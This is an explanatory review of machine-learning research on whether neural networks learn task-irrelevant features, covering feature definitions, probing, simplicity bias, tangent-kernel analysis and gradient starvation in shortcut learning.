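# Do neural networks learn task-irrelevant features alongside task-relevant ones?

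## What counts as irrelevant, and what counts as learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer fits to examples. The examples usually contain more information than the task requires. A photograph labeled "dog" also shows a lawn, the time of day and the quality of the camera, and the network receives all of this through the same pixels. Researchers disagree about what happens to the extra information. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) described a tension in earlier work over whether training suppresses task-irrelevant information or just ignores it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but some arises because "irrelevant" and "learned" each cover several things that need separate tests.

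Hermann and Lampinen also built a set of images that illustrates these terms. Each image shows one of ten shapes (a triangle, a trapezoid and so on) with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, at a random position and tilt. A computer draws the images, so the experimenter can choose which properties occur together. Most of the definitions are easiest to understand by considering a network trained to name the shape.

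### Training a network

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, as a search for a function f whose output f(x) approximates a target y, given a list of pairs (x, y). For the coloured shapes, x is a list of 150,528 numbers (three colour values for each of 224 by 224 pixels) and y, the label, is the name of the shape.

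The hidden layers lie between the input and the output. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums plus constants. The numbers a hidden layer produces for a given image are called its activations, and they are the layer's representation of that image.

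Training starts from random weights and needs a measure of error, the loss. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, use the average squared error over N examples with labels −1 and +1:

L(θ) = (1/2N) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

where θ stands for all the weights together. Classifiers with many classes more often use cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples; Hermann and Lampinen used 64 images at a time and went through the training set 90 times. They also used weight decay, a slight constant pull of every weight towards zero.

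The standard way to train a neural network is to minimise the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. The loss depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, so the designer's intentions affect it only through the labels. The loss also does not penalise the hidden layers for carrying surplus information, apart from any pressure from weight decay.

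### Four kinds of feature

A feature is any property of the input that a network could represent, such as colour, shape or the tense of a verb. A core feature predicts the label in training and wherever else the intended task arises. For a network that names shapes, the core feature is shape.

A redundant feature predicts the label but adds no information once another feature is known. If each shape in the training set always has its own texture, such as stripes for triangles and dots for trapezoids, then texture is redundant given shape, and vice versa. The match has to be exact. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives the example of two measurements that look redundant because they indicate the label equally well, but that have independent noise. Averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of √2, so a good predictor keeps both.

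A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. For example, colour is spurious if nine in ten triangles are red in the training images but triangles elsewhere come in any colour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats "shortcut" and "spurious feature" as largely synonymous. It also distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, roughly how easily a network can extract it from the input. Colour may be less predictive than shape but far more available.

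A task-irrelevant feature carries no information about the training label, either alone or in combination with other features. For example, colour is task-irrelevant when a network is trained to classify shapes and the experimenter picks each colour at random, regardless of shape.

Formal definitions of a spurious feature vary. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that, during training, the spurious feature carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and that it carry no such information after deployment. This is stricter than common usage. If shape fully determines the label, colour can add no information, so the red triangles would not qualify. Li and colleagues observe that the field has no unified definition. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure when the data change, others by its lack of a causal link to the label, and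 others by its fragility under small deliberate changes to the input. Li and colleagues' own definition depends on the errors a particular trained network makes on pairs of inputs where two features conflict. A definition based on the data is safer for studying what networks learn, because it does not presuppose the answer.

An experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between spurious and task-irrelevant features. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats; in another, on half of each. The watermark has nothing to do with telling cats from dogs in either set, but it predicts the label in the 80/20 set. They measured performance as the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks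 from the 80/20 set scored 0.92 on new images with the same pattern and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks from the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both.

A spurious feature, then, is irrelevant to the task the designer intended, but learning it reduces the training loss. Findings about spurious features therefore show how training selects among features that predict the label. They are at best indirect evidence about features that don't predict it.

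"Task-irrelevant" has to refer to the population from which the examples come, because any finite training set contains coincidences that a network could fit. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, imagine medical records that include each patient's social security number. An algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to fit the records will pick the number alone, since it identifies every patient, and will then diagnose new patients very poorly.

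### Useless alone, useful in combination

It is tempting to define an irrelevant feature as one that does not correlate with the label. Two small cases show why this fails.

Take images in which half the shapes are red and half have stripes, independently, and let the label be "yes" when exactly one of the two holds. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Half of the red images have the label "yes", and so do half of the others, so colour alone tells us nothing. The same goes for stripes. Together they settle the label completely. (How hard XOR is for gradient descent to learn is a separate matter.)

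The other case needs only subtraction. Let the label say whether the paint on a shape is dark or light, and let a lamp of varying brightness light the scene. A pixel on the shape records paint plus lamp; a pixel on the background records the lamp only. With two equally likely levels of each, there are four cases:

| Paint (the label) | Lamp | Pixel on shape | Pixel on background | Shape minus background |
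|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The background brightness is independent of the label, but subtracting it from the shape pixel raises accuracy to 100%. The shape pixel alone gives at best 75%, because it reads 1 half the time and that reading is ambiguous. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general form, in which one measurement is signal plus disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone, so the difference recovers the signal exactly.

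Statisticians call the background reading a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the medical example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good predictor must adjust the reading for age. They also analyze a case in which the two channels share only part of their noise. The best linear classifier then gives the uninformative channel −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative one, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two channels, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative and uninformative channels. The size of this ratio has no upper limit, so a large weight on a feature does not show that the feature predicts anything on its own.

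In both cases, the feature becomes informative once something else is known. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) makes this point about suppressors, which are independent of the label but dependent on it given the useful measurement. Relevance therefore has to be tested on combinations of features, and the result depends on which combinations are tested. John and colleagues tried the existing definitions on five yes/no features, where the label was X₁ XOR X₂, X₄ was always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ was always the opposite of X₃. All five features come out irrelevant when each is considered alone. If the test is what a feature adds to all the others, X₂ and X₄ come out irrelevant because either can replace the other, even though a predictor needs one of them. John and colleagues therefore called a feature strongly relevant if it adds information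 to all the rest, weakly relevant if it adds information only to some smaller subset, and irrelevant if it adds none to any subset. By these definitions, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and only X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.

*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) states the last condition in terms of probabilities, and it translates directly into information. Write I(F; Y | S) for the number of bits that feature F tells about label Y to someone who already knows the features in S. Then F is task-irrelevant if

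I(F; Y | S) = 0 for every subset S of the other features, including the empty one.

In the XOR case, colour gives 0 bits about the label on its own and 1 bit once the texture is known. The background pixel gives 0 bits on its own and half a bit once the pixel on the shape is known. Both are therefore task-relevant, although neither correlates with the label.

Nobody can check this condition feature by feature on real data. As *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) points out, the check requires going through all subsets of the other features, and with 31 features there are already over a billion subsets for each one. Experimenters instead try to make a feature irrelevant by choosing its value at random, but even that may not be enough. Clark and colleagues note that their balanced watermark could act as a suppressor where it covers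 the animal, since a good network may need to detect the watermark to discount it. The same worry applies to the shapes. Colour is independent of shape, but it changes the pixel values the network uses to find edges, so a network may encode colour because it helps identify the shape.

### Three senses of "learned"

In the weakest sense, a network has learned a feature if someone can read the feature from it. In the procedure Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers freeze a trained network's weights, run inputs through it, record the activations of one layer, and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from those activations. The feature is decodable if the probe beats chance on inputs it was not fitted to. A powerful probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang also gave probes a control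 task with random labels, which can be solved only by memorising, and subtracted the control score from the score on the real task.

A decoder can score well on a feature that training did not put there. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, because random weights preserve much of the information in the pixels. A second sense of "learned" therefore compares the same network before and after training. A feature is enhanced if it becomes more decodable and suppressed if it becomes less so.

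In language networks, a task-irrelevant feature may come from earlier training rather than from training on the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy in one of the networks, compared with 82.9% when the same design was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In networks of the same design trained on the full data, starting with random vectors instead reduced the accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

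The third sense is use. A network uses a feature if changing the feature, in the input or inside the network, changes the output. To test whether a network uses colour, one can repaint a triangle and see whether the answer is still "triangle". Inside the network, one can delete the directions in activation space from which a probe decodes the feature, a method Elazar and colleagues (2021) call amnesic probing. Deleting any directions may do damage, so their control, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removes the same number at random. One can also add a direction to the activations and see whether the behaviour shifts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept such a shift as evidence of causal influence, but warn that adding one direction may change several features at once.

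In the lamp example, whether a network "uses" the background depends on what the experimenter changes. Suppose the network has learned to subtract the background. If the experimenter edits only the background pixels, the answer changes. If the experimenter turns up the lamp and takes the picture again, both readings rise together and the answer stays the same. "Using a feature" has a clear meaning as long as the experimenter says what was changed and what was held fixed, though Haufe and colleagues take such cases as a reason to doubt that it does.

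The three tests give different results on the coloured shapes. In a network trained to name shapes, with colour random, colour remains decodable, but less so than before training. If the network names the shape correctly in every colour, it does not use colour. In a network trained to name colours, colour is decodable and used, but the comparison with the untrained network may show no enhancement because colour was already perfectly decodable before training.

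A feature can even affect the output when a probe barely detects it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same swap flipped the answer. The study tested only one network on very simple images, but one example is enough to show that neither test can replace the other.

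### The rival answers

One view is that networks keep only the simplest feature that is enough to predict the label. On this view, if colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the network relies on colour, the simpler feature, and largely loses shape. Another view is that the network keeps colour, texture and shape, and errs only in how much weight it gives each. If so, a probe should recover shape even from a network whose answers follow colour.

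A more surprising view is that networks also learn features that predict nothing, so training might strengthen a network's representation of a randomly chosen colour, or let that colour affect the output. Other kinds of learning algorithm do something similar. John and colleagues tested ID3, which builds decision trees, on a problem with four useful features, one feature that matched the label 75% of the time, and one that was pure noise. ID3 put the 75% feature at the top of its tree and later split on the noise.

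A network that has lost information about shape can produce the same outputs as one that retains that information but doesn't use it, so telling them apart requires a probe of their internal activations. To find out whether training strengthened the representation of a colour that predicts nothing, researchers must also run the same probe on the network before training.

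## Theory: what a bias towards simplicity predicts

The view that a network keeps only the simplest sufficient feature rests on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or features when several fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form, in which the output depends only on the simplest predictive feature, however useful the others are. The prediction depends on how "simple" is defined, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on a definition. Some researchers measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, some by the number of parameters a network needs, and others by how well a linear probe can recover the feature before training. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases.

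Under the four most mathematically developed definitions, a function is simple if many settings of the weights produce it, if it has a short description, if it depends on only a few directions in the input, or if it is a leading eigenfunction of the network's tangent kernel.

### Random weights and short descriptions

A network's weights determine the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) calls this mapping the parameter-function map. P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. A function with a large P(f) is simple in the sense that many weight settings produce it.

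Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, estimated P(f) for functions of seven yes/no inputs. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network and noted which function came out. They measured each function's complexity, K(f), by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The results fit a limit from the 2018 work,

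P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The first two meanings are therefore closely linked: functions that many weight settings produce have short descriptions. The converse can fail, because the formula only sets an upper limit, and a function with a short description may still be rare. Nor does the general argument behind the formula explain why networks have a bias at all. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out, it shows only that if they have one, it should favour simplicity.

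Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the other half. Trained networks did much better than chance when the target was simple. In networks with a particular non-linear function (tanh), a wider spread of initial weights weakened the bias and increased errors on simple targets. This is good evidence that the bias itself matters, since the architecture and the training method stayed the same.

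However, the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which almost exactly offsets the fall in P(f). So in the strongly biased network, random weights were about as likely to give a function at one level of complexity as at another. Although any particular simple function is far more likely than any particular complex one, complex functions as a group are not unlikely until training data exclude them.

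### A few directions in the input

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider a network simple if its output depends only on a low-dimensional projection of the input, that is, on the input's components along a few directions. If those components of image A are combined with the remaining components of image B, the network still gives its output for A. The researchers call this a bias only if a second network could classify accurately from the remaining components, which would mean that the first ignores useful information.

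Their main theorem concerns inputs that are lists of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, with labels −1 and +1. It assumes the following about the data:

- Once the label is known, the d numbers are independent of each other.
- A single threshold on x₁ separates the classes with room to spare: x₁ is at least γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one, with γ ≥ 1.
- No threshold on any other number separates them, because 0 occurs among the negatives and both −1 and +1 occur among the positives.
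- At least one other number still separates the classes perfectly by a more complicated rule, such as "positive if far from zero".

The network has one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units and trains on cross-entropy in vanishingly small steps. Its initial weights put it in the regime of rich training, which reshapes the hidden representation to fit the task. (Lazy training, by contrast, barely changes the hidden representation.) If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up computing, up to a positive constant,

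f(x) = ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁).

The output does not depend on any of the numbers x₂ to x_d, though these may include thousands of features that predict the label perfectly in a non-linear way. The proof uses an earlier result that training of this kind maximises the margin, which is the score of the worst-classified example for a given total size of weights. Putting all the weight on x₁ gives a larger margin than any division of the weight among features.

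Features that predict nothing can satisfy the assumptions too. A number drawn evenly between −1 and +1, whatever the label, meets the third condition, so the output does not depend on it either. But the theorem does not cover features that are useful only in combination, because they violate the independence assumption. In the lamp example, the readings from the shape and the background still depend on each other once the label is known, and so do colour and stripes in the XOR example.

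Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs, which they first converted into lists of 2,048 numbers with a large pretrained image network. A small network with 100 hidden units then learned to tell tench, a kind of fish, from springer spaniels with 93.1% accuracy. When the researchers kept one direction of the input and took everything else from another photograph, accuracy was still 89.9%. A new network trained only on everything else reached 91.4%, so that part of the input contained most of what the task required, even though the first network rarely depended on it for the right answer. The swap changed the first network's output scores by 29% of their size but rarely changed its answers.

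### Counting bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that would convey the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The message contains a rule, followed by whatever information the rule leaves out. If the rule gives probability p to the correct label, that label costs a further −log₂ p bits. For N examples, the expected length is

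L + N × h

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and h is the average number of bits left per label. The sender describes the rule once but has to complete every label, so accuracy matters more as N grows.

For example, a colour shortcut might take 100 bits to describe and be right 90% of the time. The sender then needs another −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per label to specify the labels exactly. A shape rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe and is always right needs no extra bits. The sender could also use no rule and list the labels at one bit each, which corresponds to memorising them.

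| Training examples | List of labels | Colour shortcut | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 bits | 147 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 569 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,919 | 1,919 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 4,790 bits | 1,000 bits |

Memorising gives the shortest total description up to about 190 examples. The colour rule then gives the shortest until about 1,900 examples (900/0.469), when the shape rule has saved the extra 900 bits needed to state it. A more reliable shortcut delays the switch to shape. If colour were right 99% of the time, the switch would come at about 11,000 examples, and if colour were always right, it would never come. After the switch, a rule that used colour as well as shape would be longer and no more accurate.

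Nobody can compute a rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description, so Marty and colleagues estimate L from a learning curve. They train a network on a few examples, measure its loss on the next batch, add that batch to the training set and start again. L is the total loss above the level at which the curve settles, so a rule counts as short if a network needs few examples to learn it. They estimate L separately for each feature, on data where no other feature is predictive, and then predict which feature a network will use when all are present, so the estimates and the test come from different training runs. But this measure defines "simple" as "quick for this kind of network to learn", so it doesn't explain why colour is quicker to learn than shape.

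In one test, networks had to classify images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or more. In one version, colour matched the label in 75% of the images. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on many relied on the digit's shape.

In another version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could give at most 85% accuracy. They also divided the images into two equal groups, reversed the link between colour and label in one of them, and marked each image's group with one of 50 patterns specific to that group, placed in the last column of pixels. Neither colour nor pattern predicts the label alone, but together they determine it, much as in the XOR example. To use them, a network must memorise all 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape, the core feature, when the training set was of intermediate size, but switched to colour and pattern when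 it was larger.

The researchers measured a network's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and recording the fall in accuracy. Across settings with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This is strong evidence about which features the networks use, although it comes from small networks with two hidden layers. The networks also shifted gradually between features, whereas the theory predicts a jump because it compares only rules that use separate features.

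A rule that combines features can be simpler than a rule that uses either feature alone. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, each joined to a handwritten digit that narrowed the answer to two classes. Digit 1, for instance, always came with a car or a cat. Du then tested the networks on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was 1, a network's output was "car" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it classified 99% of the dogs as cats. The network took one of the two bits needed to name the class from the digit, which was easier to recognise, and only the other from the photograph.

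### Shortcuts in the tangent kernel

When a network takes a training step on one image, its outputs for other images change too. The tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a step on x′ changes the output for x. For example, K is large for a red square and a red triangle if a step on the triangle changes the output for the square a lot. K is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two outputs' sensitivities to that weight. In a very wide network under lazy training, K stays almost constant.

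An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue, λ. With squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A simple feature, in this sense, is one with a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it quickly.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to shortcuts. They analyzed linear networks, which have no non-linear function between layers, on data that form clusters. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are over water, those photographs form a large cluster, and the photographs of waterbirds over land form a small one. They proved that if the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, directions towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns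 the shortcut quickly.

It also keeps its influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k is, apart from its sign,

wₖ = πₖmₖ / (v + πₖmₖ²)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, mₖ the distance of its centre from the origin, and v the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%, both at distance 1. If v is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a thirteenfold difference. If v is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96. The imbalance lasts because examples scatter around the centre of their cluster, and it almost vanishes when they don't.

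None of this depends on margin maximisation, the mechanism behind Morwani and colleagues' theorem. Lim and colleagues also showed that strongly penalising large outputs, which researchers do to prevent margin maximisation, gives a linear network the same relative weights as squared-error training. So networks may well rely on shortcuts for more than one reason.

Outside linear networks, the evidence is only suggestive. In ResNet-18, a pretrained image network, the shortcut labels in two photograph collections aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. In images of digits with a patch in one corner, larger patches aligned more closely.

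### Where the definitions disagree

Whether a parity function is simple depends on how simplicity is measured. The function tests whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Its description is very short, since specifying which 7 of 14 bits are relevant takes only about 12 bits. But some researchers measure simplicity by how little the output changes when input bits are flipped. Flipping any relevant bit reverses parity's answer, so by that standard it is as complex as a function of those bits can be. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that a bias towards low sensitivity limits what transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can learn from noisy data.

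Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on data with five easy features, which each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and one parity feature, which always did. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training set almost perfectly but failed to use a 14-bit parity. Long before 8,000 examples, under any reasonable code, the parity rule would have saved more bits on the labels than it took to describe. When Paren supplied an endless stream of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse. More data therefore does not always make a network use the more complex feature, at least within a fixed amount of training. Marty and colleagues' version of description length can accommodate this, because it measures how many examples the network itself needs.

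The other definitions also differ on which functions count as simple. A function whose output switches irregularly a thousand times along one direction depends on a one-dimensional projection but has a long description. Enlarging a patch in the corner of an image raises the patch's alignment with the kernel's top eigenfunctions but does not shorten the rule "look for the patch".

A bias towards short descriptions also implies that a network should drop a shortcut once it has learned a perfect core rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives preliminary evidence against this. When the shortcut was moderately strong, the networks eventually learned the core feature but also kept the shortcut.

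### What follows for features that predict nothing

These disagreements are about which predictive feature a network will use. For task-irrelevant features, the predictions are much more similar. If colour is random in the shape example, a rule that also depends on colour might need 20 extra bits of description, but it would not reduce h, because colour is unrelated to the label. The longer rule is therefore 20 bits worse whether there are a hundred examples or a billion. More data can justify the extra bits for a complex core feature, but never for an irrelevant one.

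Coincidences hardly change the calculation. Among a million random yes/no features, about one will match 20 given labels by luck. A rule based on that feature saves the 20 bits needed to list the labels, but specifying which of the million features to use also takes about 20 bits.

The tangent kernel leads to the same prediction for a different reason. At the start of training, the kernel depends on the inputs and the network but not on the labels, so a random colour can be a leading eigenfunction. But under squared-error training, each eigenfunction contributes to the final output in proportion to its overlap with the labels. For a random colour that overlap is zero, apart from coincidences, so the colour can go unused even when it is highly available.

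The argument from random weights supports a weaker expectation, that irrelevant features have little influence rather than none. Complex functions are so numerous that many of those that fit the training data will depend slightly on colour, on inputs where the data do not rule this out.

### The same output from different hidden layers

All these predictions are about the function from input to output, so they concern only the third sense of "learned", use, and do not settle what the hidden layers contain. Suppose one input, s, represents shape, another, c, represents colour, and the correct output is s. One network has a single hidden unit, h₁ = s, and outputs h₁. Another has two hidden units, h₁ = s + c and h₂ = c, and outputs h₁ − h₂, which also equals s. Both networks compute the same function, with the same L and the same h, but a probe can read colour perfectly from the hidden units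 of the second and not at all from those of the first.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for linear networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer can carry irrelevant directions of the input almost without restriction, as long as it is wide enough for the output weights to cancel them. To show this, the researchers chose weights that made the hidden representations of a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the outputs remained optimal. Neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs forces a network to drop the irrelevant directions.

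Keeping the weights small does force the hidden layer to represent only what the task needs. In the example, the squared weights add up to 2 in the network without colour and 5 in the network with it, so weight decay favours the first. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also limits the hidden layer to the task. But Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist and don't establish which of them gradient descent reaches.

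Morwani and colleagues' results include both outcomes. In the rich limit of their theorem, every hidden unit responds to x₁ alone, so neither the hidden layer nor the output depends on the irrelevant numbers. In their experiments with lazy training, the first-layer weights stayed spread over many directions, but the predictions depended on only a few. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, accuracy was still 99.5% when the researchers replaced everything outside two directions. In networks with more layers, training also concentrated the weights in fewer directions, but less so in the early layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even when a network trained on such digit-and-photograph images bases its output on the digit alone, the strongest directions in its weights still respond to the photograph.

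The last hidden layer of Du's networks also held some information about the photographs that the original output had not used. Accuracy was 49% on the test set, where a digit no longer narrowed the choice correctly. When Du retrained only the output layer, on data without the misleading link, accuracy rose to 68%. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 88%, which suggests that the hidden layer held less of this information than a network learns when it has only the photographs to learn from. Without a comparison with the untrained network, it is unclear whether training had strengthened that information.

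## Theory: how one predictive feature holds back another

We can't tell how much a network learns about the other features just from knowing which one is simplest. Gradient descent adjusts the weights on all predictive features at once, but at different speeds. Each feature's speed depends on how well the network already predicts the labels. A small linear model shows both effects.

### Two features in a linear model

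Suppose a classifier has to tell triangles (label y = +1) from squares (y = −1). The core feature, shape, enters the input as b_c·y. A shortcut, colour, enters as b_s·s, where s matches the label in a fraction a of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. Examples where colour matches the label form the majority, and the others form the minority. The strengths b_c and b_s say how large each feature is in the input, which is one form of availability. The classifier computes

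f = w_c b_c y + w_s b_s s

and both weights start at zero. Write C = b_c w_c and S = b_s w_s for the contributions of shape and colour to the output. The output in favour of the correct label is then C + S on majority examples and C − S on minority examples.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output in favour of the correct label. Its slope has size q = 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Each example therefore pulls on the weights in proportion to how wrong the classifier still is about it. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rates

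- core weight: b_c [a·q_maj + (1 − a)·q_min]
- shortcut weight: b_s [a·q_maj − (1 − a)·q_min]

Every example pushes the core weight up. Majority examples push the shortcut weight up too, but minority examples push it down.

At the start, both values of q are ½, so the weights grow at rates b_c/2 for shape and b_s(2a − 1)/2 for colour, the shortcut. With b_c = 1, b_s = 2 and a = 0.95, these rates are 0.5 and 0.9. Colour's weight therefore grows 1.8 times as fast at first, although colour is the less reliable feature, because its greater strength outweighs its errors. Each weight also multiplies an input of size b, so colour's contribution to the output initially grows 3.6 times as fast as shape's.

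The table below shows the numerical solution of the equations. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the last column is the contribution of shape in a classifier trained without the shortcut.

| Time | Shape, C | Colour, S | Probability of correct label, majority | Probability of correct label, minority | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
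| 1 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 80% | 32% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 93% | 25% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 96% | 30% | 2.18 |
| 22 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 98% | 50% | 3.00 |

The loss on the majority falls from the first step, while the loss on the minority rises until about time 4. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved that the two losses also start this way in very wide networks under lazy training if β_s(2a − 1) > β_c. Here β is a feature's contribution to the tangent kernel, which is b² in the linear model, so the condition is 3.6 > 1. They also trained ResNet-50, an image network, on bird photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the kind of bird. Its outputs for backgrounds alone settled much sooner than its outputs for birds alone.

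### Gradient starvation

By time 4, the classifier in the example gives majority examples the right label with 93% probability, so each one now pushes the weights only slightly. Majority examples make up 95% of the data and supplied 95% of the initial push on the core weight. The push on the core weight has therefore fallen from 0.5 to 0.10. Without the shortcut, it would still be 0.21, because the classifier would be less sure of the majority examples.

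At the very first step, shape is learned just as fast with colour present as without it. The difference lies in how soon the learning slows down. In Fazla and Hashemi's model, the growth of the core contribution initially decelerates by

(β_c² + β_c β_s (2a − 1)²)/8

which is 0.53 in the example, against 0.125 without the shortcut. Their model gives the two features entirely separate weights, so they do not compete for space in the network. The shortcut slows the core feature only by reducing the loss.

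Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation, in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned it into a definition. They look at how sensitive the output for each training example is to each weight, and split these sensitivities into independent directions, which they call features. Feature j has a strength s_j, and the trained network has a total response z_j to it. Feature i starves feature j if

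dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

that is, if making feature i stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature j. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two overlap slightly in the same examples. The proof covers networks under lazy training, with two classes and cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The "features" in it are mathematical directions, which need not line up with anything as recognisable as colour or shape.

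An experiment in the same work shows starvation without a linear approximation. A network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary through the gap and ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

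Pezeshki and colleagues proposed replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, which in their equations removes the interaction between features. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, with the task of classifying whether each digit was 5 or more. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and random errors in the labels limited any classifier that relied on the digit to 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with the penalty. On images with colour but no digit, however, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow colour. The penalty made the network's predictions from colour less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh them. This is evidence about which features the network uses, and it supports the idea that the usual problem is too little learning of the core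 feature. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers used the test setting to choose the strength of the penalty.

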